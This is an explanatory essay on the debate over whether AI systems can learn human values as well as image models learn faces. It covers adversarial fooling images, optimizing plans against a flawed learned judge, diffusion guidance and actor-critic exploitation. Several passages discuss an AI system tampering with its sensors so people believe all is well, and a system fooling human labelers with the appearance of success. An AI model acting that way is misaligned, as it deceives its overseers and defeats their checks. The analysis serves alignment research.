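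The evidence from classifiers is mixed. Unconstrained ascent on an ordinary classifier usually gives static, as Soares would expect. But in 2011, Le and colleagues made an image for a face-detecting neuron and took it as confirmation that the neuron had learned the concept of a face. Ascent on robust classifiers also produces recognizable objects. Soares's remark fits unconstrained ascent on ordinary classifiers, but it is too strong as a claim about everything a network can learn.

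### Why anyone would maximize the score

Grace's defenders replied that nobody makes faces this way. One commenter asked why, if people trained a system to plan for a paperclip factory the way they train face generators, its errors wouldn't be just as mild. Another noted that Grace had claimed only that learned models don't leave out anything important, not that discriminators withstand attack.

The other side answered that people want a learned measure of value so that they can search for things that score highly on it. One commenter compared this to writing a really good essay, which takes more than the ability to produce typical essays. The writer also has to recognize a good essay reliably, even among unusual ones.

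Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, make a similar point about superhuman performance. A face generator imitates a distribution with plenty of examples, but nobody has examples of superhuman plans. The obvious way to get such plans is to optimize against a learned judge, and current judges fail under that optimization.

They also distinguish between errors that are small everywhere and errors that are large in a few places. Let U be the true value of an outcome and U′ the learned estimate. If the two never differ by more than ε, then choosing the outcome with the highest U′ loses at most 2ε:

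```
U(chosen) ≥ U′(chosen) − ε ≥ U′(best) − ε ≥ U(best) − 2ε
```

Jenner and Treutlein agree with Grace that such errors can be harmless, but they worry about an estimate that is nearly perfect in familiar cases and badly wrong in others.

Suppose there are a million possible plans with true values between 0 and 1. The learned estimate is exactly right for all of them except one worthless plan, which it rates at 2. The average error is only 0.000002. Picking a plan at random gives the worthless one once in a million tries, but picking the highest-rated plan gives it every time. Many methods fall in between. Drawing 1,000 plans at random and keeping the highest-rated one gives the worthless plan about 0.1% of the time, and drawing a million gives it 63% of the time.

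A single distance d can't capture this difference. Ege Erdil made a similar complaint in a recorded conversation with Fernandez about the post, arguing that two sets of values that differ in any important way will differ a lot in some possible world. An average can hide errors like those on fooling images. No one could have predicted from AlexNet's error rate on test photographs that it would classify static with 99.99% confidence.

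More data won't necessarily remove such errors. Jenner and Treutlein describe a system that tampers with its sensors so that people believe all is well. People would approve of what they saw, so a measure learned from their approval would rate the tampering highly. Even a perfect model of people's stated preferences would have this flaw.

Fernandez came to see this as an important difference between faces and values. People recognize faces almost perfectly, so they notice when a generator fails, but they can't evaluate plans nearly as well. Fernandez still thought Grace had shown that if machines can learn complicated concepts, the complexity of human values is less of an obstacle than Yudkowsky had suggested. In Fernandez's view, the remaining problem is getting a system to reveal the information it has about the results of its plans.

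Erdil was less worried about AI than Grace, but he found these arguments unconvincing and put more weight on the stakes. He guessed that one or two of a million faces from the website would look very unrealistic. Developers can correct a face generator after a bad picture, but they might not get a second chance after a mistake by a very powerful system.

### Will future systems sample or maximize?

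One of Grace's defenders proposed that future systems could plan in roughly the way diffusion models make images. One network would learn what realistic sequences of events look like, and a second would steer toward good ones. The planner would sample from plans that are likely to be good rather than search for the one with the highest score. Improving the first network would make the plans more realistic, and improving the second would make the steering more accurate.

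On this view, a grotesque face corresponds to an unrealistic plan, which wouldn't work. The dangerous failure would be like asking for a picture of a happy child and getting a realistic picture of a corpse. The defender attributed such a failure to a weak judge or badly chosen settings.

This is a fair description of diffusion models at normal settings, but they move closer to maximizing as the judge's steering gets stronger. The defender conceded that too much weight on the judge produces bizarre images, and that diffusion planners then produce plans that score higher but are less realistic, but regarded this as a bad setting that nobody has to choose.

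In Dhariwal and Nichol's experiments with classifier guidance, a tenfold increase in the classifier's weight worsened the FID of one diffusion model and improved that of another. The researchers could tell which model had improved only because they had real photographs for comparison. If the outputs were plans, a higher score might be the only difference anyone could see.

Other commenters expected future systems to maximize more directly, because developers already use reinforcement learning, which trains a system to earn high rewards. In one common form, an "actor" proposes actions and a "critic" learns to score them, much like a generator and a discriminator. If people stop supplying labels, the critic stops improving, and the actor can keep finding actions that the critic overrates.

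One commenter and Grace's defender also disagreed about tree search, which explores many sequences of moves and keeps the most promising. The commenter considered it far better than diffusion planning at finding rare but valuable options, but admitted that it exploits errors in its model of the world. Grace's defender replied that tree search doesn't scale well enough for general AI, and neither of them gave measurements.

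Erdil offered an example from outside AI planning. He had heard a talk about designing proteins by training a network to predict some property from a protein's structure, then using gradients to change the structure to maximize the prediction. According to Erdil, the result is garbage. People want to use the method to design proteins that don't exist yet, and the network hasn't been trained on those.

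Another objection was that a mind needn't maximize its own concepts. Someone who wants a good relationship uses their idea of one to judge the options that occur to them, rather than searching for whatever would trigger that idea most strongly. One commenter added that an image optimized for a person's own face-detecting circuitry would probably look strange too. The brain studies give this some support, since pixel ascent on models of the brain's face region produced only parts of faces or patterns of circles. People's concept of a face might therefore also fail Soares's test, even though they recognize faces well in daily life. This supports Grace's case for systems that search as weakly as people do, but not for much stronger ones.

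### The price of staying close to known examples

A planner can guard against a faulty judge by staying close to plans that people have used before. Under the soft constraint from *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, the relative probability of two options a and b is

```
q(a) / q(b) = ( p(a) / p(b) ) × exp( β × (s(a) − s(b)) )
```

Here p is how common an option is among known examples, s is the judge's score and β is the strength of the search. If plan a is a billion times rarer than plan b, its score must be 20.7/β higher for the planner to be equally likely to choose either. This protects against strange plans that the judge overrates, but it also makes the planner less likely, by the same factor, to choose a brilliant new plan that is equally rare.

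Keeping outputs close to familiar examples is a minor limitation for faces, since people usually want faces that look like other faces. One critic of Grace's analogy argued that it would be too limiting for plans, because most good futures would look strange today. Jenner and Treutlein similarly argue that a system can't reliably do what all of humanity has failed to do unless it finds new methods. Familiar plans can also be unsafe. A person might well try to build a system that maximizes a particular score, so the constraint would do little to discourage that plan.

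Grace's defender thought a planner could avoid the problem by retraining on its own simulated plans, so that new kinds of plan gradually became familiar. Retraining would also shift p toward whatever the judge scores highly, which would weaken the protection. The defender acknowledged this bias but expected developers could adjust for it.

The critic also predicted that if someone trained a diffusion model on every kind of image except faces, then used a classifier to guide it toward faces, getting good faces would be "really fiddly or impossible" and most would be nightmarish. This would be a good test because only the classifier would have been trained on faces. Nobody in the discussion reported running it.

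The results from the ImageNet-trained generator that Nguyen and colleagues used in 2016 are weak evidence in each direction. The generator did badly on faces. ImageNet has no class for faces, though people appear in many of its photographs. But the generator did well on kinds of places, which weren't what it was trained on either.

The outcome would depend partly on how much the judging model contributes. Grace's defender assumed that a discriminator learns only the boundaries between categories and lacks the information to generate good images. Fort and Whitaker have since argued the opposite, citing recognizable scenes made with CLIP and no trained generator. They also used their layered images in an older method for copying a picture's style. Compared with ordinary pixels, the results had less high-frequency noise, took fewer steps and looked more pleasing to them, though they call the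 comparison somewhat subjective. If a judging model can supply this much information, guiding a generator toward something absent from its training data may be easier than the critic predicted.

### Improving the judge along with the planner

Much of the argument assumed a fixed judge, and Grace's defender asked why anyone would freeze one. Erdil had described how a GAN's generator, if it keeps training after the discriminator stops, eventually finds a defect in the discriminator and produces images that are obviously wrong to a person. The defender proposed training both continually and testing planners in closed simulations before letting them act. The defender also took encouragement from the history of image models, in which superhuman recognition came well before realistic generation. Judging plans might likewise be easier than making them.

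Experiments on fooling images partly support this. Retraining a digit classifier on evolved patterns failed even after many rounds, but DAT, which makes new images by gradient ascent at every training step, produced classifiers whose ascent leads to realistic pictures. However, DAT's training labels are automatic and always correct, because each image is either a photograph or one generated during training. A judge of plans would lack this advantage.

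The critic argued that even replacing the learned judge with a large number of perfect human labelers wouldn't be enough. If a task is very hard, it might be easier for a system to produce something that looks like success from the outside than to do the work. Fooling the labelers would therefore have to be at least as hard as doing the task. Grace's defender was more optimistic about such labelers, and hoped that simulations would catch deception. The defender also suggested giving the system a simpler goal than human values, such as increasing people's ability to do whatever they want.
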